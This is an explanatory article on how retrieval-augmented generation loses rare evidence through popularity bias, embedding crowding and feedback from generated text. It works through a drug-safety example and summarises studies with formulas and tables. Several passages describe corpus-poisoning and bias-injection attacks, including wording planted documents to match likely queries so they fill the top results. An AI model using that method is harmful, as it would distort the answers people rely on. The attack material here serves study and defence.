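# How retrieval-augmented generation loses minority evidence: popularity bias, bias-injection attacks and defences

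## How a retrieval system chooses evidence, and how evidence goes missing

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and a language model writes its answer from them. Without retrieval, a language model has only its parameters, the numbers set during training, which are hard to update or inspect. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, attached a searchable copy of Wikipedia to a language model, so that its operators could change the information available to it by changing the documents. Google tells website owners that AI Overviews and AI Mode, the written answers in its search engine, use RAG over the ordinary Search index.

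In a RAG system, a retriever scores documents against a query and ranks them, and a generator, which is a language model, reads the retrieved documents and writes the answer. The generator typically receives a handful of passages out of millions, so a relevant passage may play no part in the answer. This is most likely to happen to minority evidence, which is relevant evidence, correct or not, that few documents in a collection contain. Some of it is lost to popularity bias, in which the system selects common, familiar or much-cited material more often than its relevance warrants. Some is lost to corpus poisoning, in which somebody adds or alters documents to change a system's answers.

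### From question to answer

Suppose a doctor asks a system, "Does this drug damage the liver?" Before the question arrives, the system has already cut its documents into passages. A neural network called an encoder has turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Lewis and colleagues had 21 million passages of 100 words each. Their encoder came from DPR, the retriever in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020). DPR represents each passage with 768 numbers, and a companion encoder does the same for the doctor's question.

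The retriever then compares the question with the passages. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when one pictures them as arrows:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(d)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(d)\rVert}$$

E(q) and E(d) are the embeddings of the query and the document. The top line multiplies them entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Embeddings that point the same way score 1, and embeddings at right angles score 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. DPR uses only the top line, which gives the same score when every embedding has length 1.

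This design is fast because the encoder can process the whole collection in advance. But each passage's score depends only on that passage and the question. The score therefore doesn't reflect whether a passage is the only one to report liver damage or the hundredth to repeat that the drug is safe.

In top-k retrieval, the system then passes only the k highest-ranked documents to the generator, often about five. *Towards Fair RAG* (Kim and Diaz, 2024) describes a document's exposure to the generator as a step function that is 1 for every rank up to k and 0 for every rank after it. In the paper's example, four running-shoe companies are equally relevant to a shopper's question and k is two, so two of the companies will probably not appear in the answer. Repeating the query does not help, because an ordinary retriever returns the same ranking each time.

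The size of k varies a lot. Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 or 10, Karpukhin and colleagues had 20 to 100 in mind, and OpenAI's file-search tool for developers passes on at most 20 chunks by default, each of 800 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some systems also set a minimum score, though a high one may exclude useful chunks, according to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide. Raising k brings only a modest gain. On Natural Questions, a test set of real Google queries, DPR placed a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions and in its top 100 for 85.4%.

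Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together and scores the pair again. It can move a document up from rank 40, but it can't recover one that is outside the pool. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) makes this point about scientific search, where the pool is often on the right topic but far from the right methods. The experts in *FootprintRAG* (2026), a study of literature exploration, similarly worried that truncation may hide useful evidence, especially on interdisciplinary topics and where terminology varies. For example, a case report that mentions only "raised transaminases" might well score as less similar to the doctor's question than a leaflet containing the words "liver damage".

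Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of dimensions in an embedding also limits how many different top-k sets a retriever can return. With enough documents, there are some combinations that no query will return. A balanced set of five documents could be one of them, though the theorem isn't specific to minority evidence.

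Finally, the generator produces an answer from the retrieved passages. It also draws on what it learned in training, so it can sometimes supply a fact that the passages lack. Lewis and colleagues' system, built on BART-large (a small model by present standards), correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. This probably helps less with minority evidence, which was presumably scarce in the training text as well.

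Early pipelines typically retrieved once per question, while newer agents search, examine the results and search again, according to *ITER* (2026), a paper on retrievers for search agents. Google's "query fan-out" sends several related queries at the same time. Both approaches give a rare document more chances to be retrieved. However, each search can still end in a ranked list with a cut-off, and *ITER* keeps that arrangement while improving the retriever that produces the list.

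### How popularity gets in

The cosine formula does not include citations, links or readership, so a plain embedding retriever has no access to a citation count unless the passage mentions one. Popularity has to affect retrieval indirectly, which it can do in several ways.

Popularity affects retrieval most directly through a search index that already uses it for ranking. Google's RAG features rely on its core ranking systems, which, according to Google's guide, still include PageRank, a system based on links between pages. Google says that Scholar weighs where a document appeared, who wrote it, and how often and how recently other scholars have cited it. Beel and Gipp (2009), in *Google Scholar's Ranking Algorithm*, tried to reverse-engineer the ranking and found that citation count was the heaviest factor, though the weights may have changed since. Scholar Labs, an AI tool that Google (2025)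 introduced for research questions, now runs its searches on Scholar.

OpenScholar, a system for answering scientific questions, searches 45 million papers using both their text and their citation counts (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024, *OpenScholar*). An embedding search takes the 100 closest passages based on text alone, and a keyword search takes the ten most-cited papers for each keyword. The reranker then adds a normalised citation count to its relevance score, so a paper with few citations, such as a new safety report that nobody has cited yet, can lose its place even if the embedding search found it. The training data was also built starting from top-cited papers. A citation count is an easily obtained sign that other researchers found a paper worth using, and the system performs well. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced that the journal had accepted the paper.

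Evidence can also go missing more subtly, through repetition. If fifty documents make the same claim, each gets its own score and its own chance at the top five. Many similar documents on a more common subject can then displace a rare document from the top k. This effect is called crowding, and *The Crowded Embedding Space* (Ashrafi and Roth, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of it. In science, the imbalance may start before retrieval. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), on publication bias and automated research, argues that retrieval can bring positive findings into the context more often than negative ones. Some systems have partial remedies. OpenScholar admits at most three passages per paper, while Google filters near-duplicate pages and generally shows no more than two listings from one site. These rules catch copies and dominant sites, but they would miss fifty different sites that make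 the same claim in different words.

A retriever that uses no popularity data can still favour familiar answers, because its encoder starts as a language model and retains facts learned in training. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) compared pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer they named. The more strongly a retriever's underlying language model favoured one answer, the higher the retriever tended to score the sentence containing it. This held for all eight retrievers tested (DPR, three versions of Spider, Contriever, E5-large and two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding), with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52.

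And once the passages arrive, the generator may give more weight to those that carry a famous name or a large citation count.

### Twenty documents, three of which report a harm

Go back to the doctor's question and suppose the collection holds 20 relevant documents. Seventeen report no liver damage and three report some. Suppose also that the retriever has no bias whatever, so that its top five amount to a random draw from the twenty. The chance that all three harm reports miss the cut is the number of ways to pick five documents from the seventeen, divided by the number of ways to pick five from all twenty:

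$$\frac{\binom{17}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}}=\frac{6188}{15504}\approx 0.40$$

The generator would receive no evidence of the harm in 40% of cases with five documents, and in about 10% with ten.

Adding seven documents to the majority side leaves the three harm reports in place and unchanged, but they are now three among 27, and a draw of five misses all three about 53% of the time. A draw of seven would roughly restore the old odds.

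The calculation is the same wherever the seven documents came from. They might be news stories about one reassuring trial, or a manufacturer might have planted them. If they were planted, the poisoning share, which is the proportion of documents on the topic that the attacker planted, would be 7 in 27, about 26%. In practice, there is no sharp line between ordinary repetition and deliberate planting. Google's spam policy covers people who write separate pages for every likely variant of a query, mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers, and such pages need not contain anything false.

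A random draw is only a baseline, since no real retriever works that way. Harm reports that happen to match the doctor's wording may take the first three places, but if they rank sixth, seventh and eighth, a system with k of five will miss them every time. An attacker has a further advantage over the innocent repeater because he can word the planted documents to imitate the likely question. If all seven outrank everything else, they fill the top five and the 53% rises to 100%.

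If the seven new documents had supported the harm side instead, then by the same calculation a draw of five would miss that side only about 8% of the time, and a rare claim would look like an active controversy.

### When the answers join the collection

The extra documents might also come from the system's own answers, if people publish them and the retriever later finds them. This feedback is the second half of the echo chamber effect, in which answers repeat the dominant view and can then influence what is written and retrieved later. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (2024) instead uses the term for a model that reinforces what a particular user already believes. *Spiral of Silence* (2024) distinguishes the echo chamber effect from its own subject, the gradual loss of human-written text from search results as machine-written text multiplies.

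Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated the feedback. They had a model answer a question from web pages, expanded an answer into an article, added the article to the sources, and repeated this. They used models from OpenAI (including GPT-5.2), Google and Anthropic on 1,019 questions, and 79.6% of their 1,528 simulations ended with the model giving essentially the same response every time. This collapse did not occur when the model's own articles were kept out of the sources. When the question was who the best streamers on Twitch, a video site, were, each streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none after five rounds. One streamer mentioned in half of the first answers was now in all ten, while another who was often mentioned early on no longer appeared.

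When Druck and Smith ran that question nine times, different names survived each time. So the loop narrows the range of answers without reliably favouring the view that was dominant at the start, which is a weaker effect than "echo chamber" suggests. The set-up also made collapse more likely, because two of its three versions put the model's articles straight into the context without having them compete in a search, and none added new human writing along the way. The experiment therefore shows that the loop can close, but the 79.6% figure shouldn't be read as a forecast for the web.

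### Rare and right, rare and wrong

The three harm reports may or may not be correct, but when minority documents like these are correct, they are the ones the doctor most needs. A real but uncommon side effect usually first appears in a few reports, alongside many trials that were too small to detect it. A failed replication is similarly outnumbered, as a single paper that contradicts the original finding and all the work built on it.

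*Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) uses the question "Is the HPV vaccine safe for adolescents?" to illustrate an attack with true but one-sided passages. Before the attack, the answer cites extensive clinical trials and monitoring across millions of doses. Afterwards, it mentions concerns among some experts and reports of persistent fatigue. Passages about those reports are rare, as the liver reports are, and an embedding gives no way to tell the two apart. The difference is whether anyone has looked for the effect in a population large enough to show it, as people have for the vaccine, and what they found. A suspicion may have few documents behind it because it is new, or because researchers checked it and stopped pursuing it.

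How common a claim is does not establish whether it is true. *Dead Science Walking* notes that models can reproduce false beliefs that are frequent in their training text. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested models from families including Llama, Qwen, Phi, Gemma and Falcon on multiple-choice questions in which every wrong option was more famous than the right one. Correctness was negatively correlated with the popularity of the chosen option in every family, from −0.76 to −0.95. These correlations are less striking than they look, because when the right option is always the least famous, even random guessing would tend to produce a negative correlation. The questions do at least show that the correct answer can be less famous than the wrong ones.

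A remedy that ranks documents higher because they are rare will raise both the early safety signal and the discarded suspicion.

### What different kinds of study can establish

In theory, the way retrieval works can cause evidence to be lost even without an attacker or faulty training. Ashrafi and Roth model a simplified system that returns a single document, where each question has one correct document and the others are scattered at random around it. Under these assumptions, the chance of finding the correct document falls exponentially as the area around it becomes more crowded. Researchers would have to measure how crowded any real collection is.

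Controlled tests are better at finding causes. Avigad and colleagues changed only the answer in a sentence, so the difference in score could not come from style or length. That control required artificial material, so they used template sentences with one-token answers, and only cases in which the model already leaned towards the standard answer. They say their preference rates do not carry over to factual queries in general.

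Auditing a system's output on real material makes the scale of a problem easier to estimate but its cause harder to identify. Audits also need a proxy for what they are meant to measure. *Topic Is Not Agenda* uses clusters of papers that cite one another to represent research agendas. It acknowledges that these clusters are a proxy and that it measured only scientific literature.

Attack experiments show what an adversary could do with a given degree of access, and whether an adversary would have that access is often the assumption to check. Wu and Saxena object that an earlier attack, Topic-FlipRAG, required permission to edit documents already in the database. Their own attack only requires posting passages where the system will collect them. An attack that works in the laboratory proves that the weakness exists, but its success rate doesn't measure how many people exploit it.

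## Mathematical models: how common material crowds out rare material

Adding seven more reassuring documents to the doctor's collection made the three harm reports harder to find, although the reports themselves had not changed. Ashrafi and Roth describe this effect geometrically, using film noir as one example. Noir plots resemble those of ordinary crime films, so the embeddings of both lie in the same region. As crime films accumulate, more of them happen to lie closer to a noir fan's query than the film the fan wants.

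The doctor's question was neutral, but the noir fan is looking for the rare material with a query that already lies near it, so the search should be easier.

### Counting the documents in the way

Ashrafi and Roth start with a static model, in which the embeddings are fixed. Each query is a point in d-dimensional space and has one correct document, its target, at a distance ε. The retriever returns the document nearest to the query, which for embeddings of length 1 is also the one with the highest cosine similarity. The retrieval ball is centred on the query and has the target on its surface. The search succeeds only if no other document lies inside this ball.

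To work out the odds, the model scatters the other documents at random, each independently of the rest, which statisticians call a Poisson process. If λ is the density of documents around the query and V is the volume of the ball, the ball contains λV documents on average. The probability that it contains none is

$$P_{\text{success}}=e^{-\lambda V},\qquad V=\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\,\varepsilon^{d}$$

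Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. In two dimensions, V is the area of a circle, πε². The search succeeds 37% of the time with one interfering document expected in the ball, 14% with two, and less than 1% with five.

Most systems return more than one document, so the model then adds a shortlist of L candidates, which a reranker will sort. The target makes the shortlist as long as fewer than L documents lie inside the ball. If a share I of the majority documents falls inside the ball, and there are N_maj majority documents in total, the expected number of interfering documents is Λ = N_maj × I, and

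$$P(\text{target on shortlist})=\sum_{j=0}^{L-1}\frac{e^{-\Lambda}\Lambda^{j}}{j!},\qquad N_c=\frac{L}{I_{\min}}$$

N_c is the critical majority size, and I_min is the smallest value of I for any minority query. Once the majority is larger than N_c, the expected number of interfering documents exceeds L for every minority query. Ashrafi and Roth prove that the chance of making the shortlist then falls roughly exponentially as the majority grows.

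Ashrafi and Roth suggest that operators could use this threshold as an early warning, but it would come rather late. Because I_min is the smallest share, N_c describes the best-placed minority query, and every other minority query reaches its own limit, L/I, sooner. Operators would do better to estimate the limit for individual queries.

### A worked case

In Ashrafi and Roth's synthetic test, the majority documents form a bell-shaped cloud in two dimensions with a standard deviation of 1. The minority query lies 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, its target is 0.5 away from it, and the shortlist has 20 places. The density of the cloud at the query is about 0.052 and the area of the circle is about 0.785, so the circle holds roughly 4.1% of the majority. Therefore

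$$N_c\approx\frac{20}{0.041}\approx 490$$

With 250 majority documents, about ten fall inside the circle, and the target makes the shortlist 99.6% of the time. That rate falls to 47% with 490 majority documents and to less than 2% with 750. Ashrafi and Roth's simulation closely followed the theoretical curve. They call the drop a phase transition, a physics term for an abrupt change such as freezing.

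A longer shortlist delays the fall in success but makes it more abrupt. With 20 places, success falls from 90% to 10% when the majority grows only 1.8-fold, from about 360 documents to about 630. With a single place, the same fall would take a 22-fold increase and would look gradual.

Distance from the centre matters even more. Moving the query and its target from 1.5 to three standard deviations from the centre would raise the threshold from 490 to nearly 12,000. Extra dimensions also delay the collapse. Rare material on a distinct subject is therefore fairly safe, and the material most at risk is at the edge of a popular subject, like noir beside crime.

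Documents in real collections tend to cluster, and Ashrafi and Roth argue that clustering brings the collapse on sooner. In their comparison, the threshold was about 200,000 majority documents when they were scattered evenly and about 5,000 when they formed ten clusters. But the clustered documents were also more likely to interfere on average. Each document had a 0.005% chance of interfering in the even scatter. In the clustered version, the chance was 1.2% for documents in clusters near the query, which made up 30% of clusters on average, and almost zero for the rest. That averages 0.36%, which is 72 times higher, so the comparison can't show the effect of clustering alone.

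### Tests on real embeddings

Ashrafi and Roth then ran four tests with real material. They encoded text with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that produces 384 numbers per text, and images with CLIP ViT-B/32, which produces 512 per image. In each test they kept a small set of minority items unchanged, kept adding similar majority items, and measured recall@1, the share of minority queries for which the top result was correct.

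| Collection | Fixed minority | Majority added | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site | 100 pairs of duplicate questions | 200,000 to 250,000 other questions | Near-perfect at first, falling after 25,000; below 0.6 at about 200,000 |
| 20 Newsgroups, a set of online forum posts | 100 posts about Mac hardware | About 18,000 posts on 19 other topics | Roughly 0.2 at 15,000 |
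| Film plots from Wikipedia | 50 film noir plots | About 5,000 action, thriller and crime plots | Below 0.2 at about 2,000 |
| CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs | 50 otters | About 12,000 images of 24 similar mammals | Below 0.3 near 12,000 |

In the Quora test, the retriever had to find the one question that duplicated the query. For noir plots and otters, any other member of the minority counted as correct. For the newsgroup posts, Ashrafi and Roth defined the correct answer as the minority post whose embedding was closest to the query.

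The last three tests therefore had to start near 100%, because in a collection of only otters, an otter's nearest neighbour is another otter. The later fall is a real finding, but it has to be compared with chance. Once there are 2,000 crime plots, the other noir plots make up only 2.4% of the collection, so even a recall of 0.1 would be about four times what random selection gives. The labels also exaggerate the errors somewhat. A crime film can have more in common with a particular noir film than most other noir films do, and some of the added Quora questions may be unmarked duplicates of a target.

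The Quora results don't look much like a phase transition, either. As the majority grew eightfold, from 25,000 to 200,000 documents, recall fell from near-perfect to just under 0.6. The formula for a single place gives about the same slope. If success is 60% at 200,000 documents, the formula predicts 94% at 25,000. The results therefore support the exponential formula, but they show a gradual decline.

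Raising the number of results from one to ten brought only modest gains in all four tests. Ashrafi and Roth also checked whether reranking would help recover the Mac posts. They gave shortlists of various lengths to a standard cross-encoder reranker and compared it with a hypothetical perfect one. Even the perfect reranker failed on short lists, because the target wasn't on them. Longer lists included the missing posts, which helped the perfect reranker. But the cross-encoder stopped improving or got worse beyond about 100 candidates, because it failed to pick out the missing posts from many similar ones.

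This may be a harsh test of reranking, and a stronger reranker might do better. The cross-encoder was trained on MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions that don't much resemble newsgroup posts, and its score depended on how well its results matched an embedding model's choice of the correct post.

All four tests used exact search, which compares the query with every item. Large systems usually save time by following links between neighbouring documents in a graph instead. Ashrafi and Roth expect this to make crowding worse, but they did not measure it. Their reason is that the paths tend to lead to hubs, which are documents that are near neighbours of very many queries.

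### A cliff or a slope

Reimers and Gurevych (2020) made the geometric argument before RAG became popular. In *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, they also assumed one relevant document and showed that an irrelevant one is more likely to outrank it as the collection grows, and less likely as the number of dimensions increases. They then put the correct passages for 6,980 real Bing queries into a collection and enlarged it to 8.8 million passages. Their score averages one divided by the rank of the correct passage, counting zero when that passage falls outside the top ten. The score for their best embedding retriever, built on DistilRoBERTa, fell from 91.5 (out of 100) with 10,000 passages to 79.4 with 100,000, 56.1 with a million and 28.6 with the full collection.

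BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, did worse, falling from 79.9 to 17.6 over the same range. Embeddings are evidently not the only method that loses a fixed target as the collection grows, and Ashrafi and Roth's tests had no keyword baseline to separate the effect of embeddings from that of collection size. Part of the fall is an artefact, because MS MARCO usually marks only one passage as relevant even when several would answer the query.

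To avoid that problem, Reimers and Gurevych filled the collection with random strings of letters, which cannot be relevant to any query. BM25 never ranked a random string above the correct passage. Their best embedding retriever did so for 2.12% of queries with 100,000 strings and 7.03% with 100 million.

That second figure is surprisingly low. If every query were equally vulnerable, the exponential formula would turn a failure rate of 2.12% into almost 100% after a thousandfold increase. The most likely explanation is that a few queries have random strings close by and fail early, while most have none nearby and are hardly affected.

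In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) model such mixtures mathematically. Each stored item's chance of survival declines exponentially, much as in Ashrafi and Roth's model, but the items have neighbourhoods of different densities. The average over all items therefore declines as a power law, a smooth curve with a long tail. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) likewise reports a steady decline for its simplest RAG set-up, which lost 0.115 for every tenfold growth in the collection. Some more elaborate set-ups, which compress the retrieved passages and keep track of documents, stayed roughly flat.

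So individual documents can drop out abruptly while average performance declines gradually. Anyone who monitors a system by its average recall could miss the loss of a few rare documents, because it would barely change the average.

### When the rare side grows too

Ashrafi and Roth give each query a single target. They also prove that a few extra targets delay the threshold, but the decline after it is still exponential. This result relies on the strong assumption that the number of targets stays fixed as the collection grows.

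Suppose instead that the densities of common and rare documents both double. The nearest correct document will then usually be closer to the query, and the retrieval ball will shrink to half its volume on average. Common documents are twice as dense in half the volume, so the expected number of interfering documents stays the same. In the model, crowding therefore depends on the local ratio of common to rare documents, and growth that preserves this ratio does not increase crowding.

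This helps explain why bigger collections often improve RAG. *Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) enlarged a web collection from about 22 million documents to 264 million while always passing eight chunks to the generator. On Natural Questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 32.5% to 37.7% for Qwen3-14B and from 16.7% to 25.1% for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Most of the gain came from the first increases in collection size. Accuracy rose because the eight chunks contained the answer more often, so adding millions of mostly irrelevant pages did not crowd the answers out.

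Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, found the same with a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens and generators such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. General web text made up 83% of the collection, yet the retriever, a version of Contriever, tended to find documents from the question's field. Performance on trivia and search questions kept improving as the collection grew. The benefit was less consistent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

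Both results count against any general claim that large collections bury specialist material. They are less informative about minority evidence, because the typical trivia question has an answer that many web pages repeat, and a larger crawl adds more such pages. A safety report that nobody has followed up stays a single document however much the collection grows, so the fixed target is a reasonable description of that case.

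Ashrafi and Roth also assume that the supply of documents on a subject is proportional to the demand for it. Their conclusion that crowding particularly harms users with minority interests depends on this assumption, although the threshold depends only on how many documents lie near the query. If a subject had many documents but few readers, the more popular subject next to it would be at risk instead. Planted documents also violate the assumption, because an attacker can supply material that nobody has asked for.

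### Would a better encoder help?

The text tests all relied on MiniLM, which may be unusually prone to crowding. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Forgetting* that MiniLM's retrieval failed completely once each target had 20 or more distractors from the same Wikipedia article. They also tested embeddings from BGE-large, a bigger encoder, at several sizes. Tens of thousands of distractors made retrieval noticeably worse when the embeddings were cut to 64 dimensions, but had almost no effect at 256 or more.

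Barman and colleagues nevertheless argue that a larger embedding offers little protection, because MiniLM, BGE-base and BGE-large all concentrate their variation in about 16 effective dimensions, whatever their nominal size. That number depends heavily on the measurement method. In *The Price of Meaning*, Barman and colleagues give 158 for BGE-large using the same measure without first compressing the embeddings, and 10.6 using a measure of local variation, which they consider the relevant one. They also report that widening BGE-large from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions made no difference, but they did this by adding zeros, which carry no information and so could not have helped.

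Training a larger embedding from the start is a better test. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that retrieval keeps improving with embedding size on tasks similar to the training task, with diminishing returns. Better training may help much more. With 8.8 million passages, increasing the embedding from 128 to 768 dimensions raised Reimers and Gurevych's score only from 27.3 to 28.6. Training with hard negatives, passages that look relevant but aren't, raised the 768-dimension score from 17.3 to 28.6.

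Ashrafi and Roth's figures therefore can't be carried over to a current encoder. The collapse at 2,000 crime plots occurred with MiniLM on film genres. Another encoder might separate noir from crime much better, or might collapse only with more crime plots.

### Filtering before the search

Ashrafi and Roth propose metadata filtering as a remedy. The system uses a label such as genre to restrict the search before it compares embeddings. If the noir fan's query runs only over films labelled noir, no crime film can take a place in the results, however many the collection contains.

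They do not run the tests themselves. Some systems already filter, but for different reasons. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) describes a company's system that first narrows the search to the right product category, for speed and precision. Filtering can also lose evidence. In *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025), a step that filtered files and rewrote the query lowered the share of needed claims retrieved from 50.7% to 47.7%, though the quality of the answers held up. Either the filtering or the rewriting could have caused the drop.

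The greater difficulty is that someone must already have created the right label. Film noir has one because it is a recognised genre. The doctor could filter by the drug's name, but all 20 documents would pass, leaving the proportions unchanged. A filter for "reports liver damage" would work only if someone had already read the documents and recorded what they found. Filtering by document type is more realistic here, since medical databases usually label case reports and trials separately. Searching only case reports would at least keep the trials from filling every place.

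### When feedback moves the documents

So far the embeddings have stayed still. In their second model, Ashrafi and Roth let them move, as they might in a system that retrains its retriever on feedback from users. Each query pulls document embeddings towards the places where users search, while random noise in the learning process spreads them out. When the pull is much stronger than the noise, the density of documents settles at

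$$\rho_D^*(x)=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{C}\ln\frac{\rho_G(x)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here ρ_G(x) is how often users ask about the point x, C is the number of documents multiplied by the volume of a retrieval ball, and τ is a threshold. No documents remain wherever ρ_G(x) is below τ.

The system minimises the share of queries that have no document within reach. Each extra document near a subject brings diminishing returns, so the first prevents more failures than the tenth. Documents move until no further move would reduce that share. If hardly anyone asks about a subject, even its first document prevents fewer failures than one more document on a popular subject would, so that first document moves away.

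A subject with 100 times the threshold demand gets only twice as many documents as a subject with ten times the threshold demand, so moderately unpopular subjects get more documents than their share of queries would suggest. The threshold also falls as C rises, so adding documents to the collection leaves fewer subjects with no documents. The density reaches exactly zero only in the limit where the noise vanishes, because any noise leaves a low density of documents everywhere.

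The moving model also counts any document near the query as a success, whereas in the static model such a document gets in the way of the target. The moving model's result is therefore a separate argument about how a system allocates its documents, and it doesn't follow from the crowding in the static model.

Ashrafi and Roth simulated the process with 50 noir plots and 500 crime and mystery plots, sending 98% of queries to the majority. At each step, every document with a cosine similarity above 0.35 to the query moved towards it. Recall for noir queries stayed above 0.8 until about step 1,500, even as the two clusters drifted steadily together, then fell below 0.1 within 500 steps. An operator watching only recall would have had little warning, but could have detected the problem from the start by measuring the distance between the clusters.

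It is doubtful that a deployed system would behave like this. Many RAG systems compute their document embeddings once and then keep them fixed, so the model doesn't apply to them. When a company does retrain its encoder, the encoder still computes each embedding from the text, while the simulation let the embeddings drift freely. The usual contrastive training also pulls relevant passages closer to a query and pushes unrelated ones away. The simulation, as Ashrafi and Roth describe it, only pulled passages closer, which makes the two clusters much more likely to merge.

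### When generated text joins the collection

Feedback can also add documents instead of moving them, which requires no retraining. *Spiral of Silence* simulated this kind of feedback over ten rounds, using 200 questions from each of four question-answering sets. Five language models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, LLaMA2-13B-Chat, Qwen-14B-Chat, Baichuan2-13B-Chat and ChatGLM3-6B) wrote answers, which were added to the collection before the next round. The retrievers were BM25, Contriever, BGE-Base and LLM-Embedder, some with rerankers.

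After the first round, with five generated texts per question, generated text filled 80.7% of the top five places on Natural Questions when BGE-Base was the retriever and 34.1% when BM25 was. By the tenth round, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 on all four question sets. The volume of new text explains much of this. If each model added one text per question in every round, each question would have 50 generated texts after ten rounds, enough to fill the top 50.

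The share of questions with a correct answer in the top five documents fell by 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA, a set about entities of varying popularity, between the first and last rounds, but the generators' answers stayed about as accurate. Nearly all the top documents came to contain the right answer for questions a model answered correctly, while almost none did for questions it answered wrongly. Early mistakes became hard to undo, and fewer than 1% of questions switched between right and wrong in later rounds.

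Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, found a similar pattern with newer models. For each of 1,000 search questions, they took ten web pages and added as many as 20 articles that GPT-5-nano had put together from those pages. When generated articles made up 67% of the pool, they filled about 80% of the top ten, both with BM25 and with GPT-5-nano as the ranker. A random draw would have given them 67% of the places, so quantity again explains most of their share. The articles were also more often correct than the original pages (66.8% against 51.7%), which may explain some of the rest. Answer accuracy barely changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with GPT-5-nano.

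Retrievers may also add a bias toward human or LLM-written text, and its direction seems to depend on their training. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared human passages with Llama 2 paraphrases of them. Before fine-tuning, Contriever scored higher on the human versions of the Natural Questions passages (23.5 against 19.6). After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, it scored higher on the paraphrases (32.5 against 25.9). For other retrievers that had not been fine-tuned, the direction of the bias varied between datasets.

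The generator can narrow the results further. Druck and Smith found in simulations that a single article written by the model could start a collapse, because the model cited its own articles disproportionately often, even after they controlled for quality. In one experiment, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22% to 89%.

Each of these simulations shows that generated text can take over the top ranks and that answer accuracy is a poor guide to whether this has happened. They fit the static crowding model fairly well, since each round adds documents close to the query while the number of human-written ones stays the same. They don't show the long quiet period of Ashrafi and Roth's feedback simulation, because in *Spiral of Silence* the rankings shifted in the first round.

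None of them tracked minority evidence directly. They compared the amounts of human-written and generated text, or measured how varied the answers were, but a generated article can also repeat a minority view. *Spiral of Silence* comes closest to a direct test, because it tracked human-written documents that contained the correct answer. Their average rank worsened over the ten rounds. When the models answered correctly, generated documents with the same answer replaced them, but when the models answered wrongly, all correct documents fell in rank, whether human-written or generated.

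## Controlled tests of retrievers: what they prefer when relevance is equal

In the crowding model, the document nearest to the query ranks first, but the distances are simply assumed. To find out what affects these distances, researchers give a retriever two documents that are about equally relevant but differ in one feature. The retriever "prefers" the one it scores higher. If the three harm reports in the doctor's collection have features that lower their scores, they are at a disadvantage even before anyone adds a competing document.

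### The expected answer

Avigad and colleagues built their sentence pairs from facts in public databases. One question asks for Mukul Roy's country of citizenship. The recorded answer is India, and the alternative, Bulgaria, comes from the answers to other citizenship questions. In the answer contrast, the two sentences are identical except that one gives Roy's citizenship as Indian and the other as Bulgarian. In the wrong-relation contrast, the sentence giving Bulgarian citizenship is paired with "Mukul Roy died in India", which contains the recorded answer but isn't about citizenship.

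To measure what each retriever expects, Avigad and colleagues reattached the part of the original language model that predicts words. They then had it complete a sentence such as "Mukul Roy is a citizen of". The knowledge score is

$$x=\log p(\text{India})-\log p(\text{Bulgaria})$$

With natural logarithms, a score of 3 means the model rates India about 20 times as likely as Bulgaria. This step involves no search or documents. For each retriever, the researchers drew 1,000 cases with a positive score and checked whether a higher score went with a larger retrieval gap between the two sentences.

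| Retriever | Answer contrast: correlation | Answer contrast: expected answer preferred | Wrong-relation contrast: correlation | Wrong-relation contrast: wrong relation preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 36.6% |
| Spider | 0.29 | 66.9% | 0.22 | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | 0.41 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 0.48 | 75.5% | 0.26 | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 0.13 | 38.2% |
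| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 0.30 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 0.29 | 65.0% |

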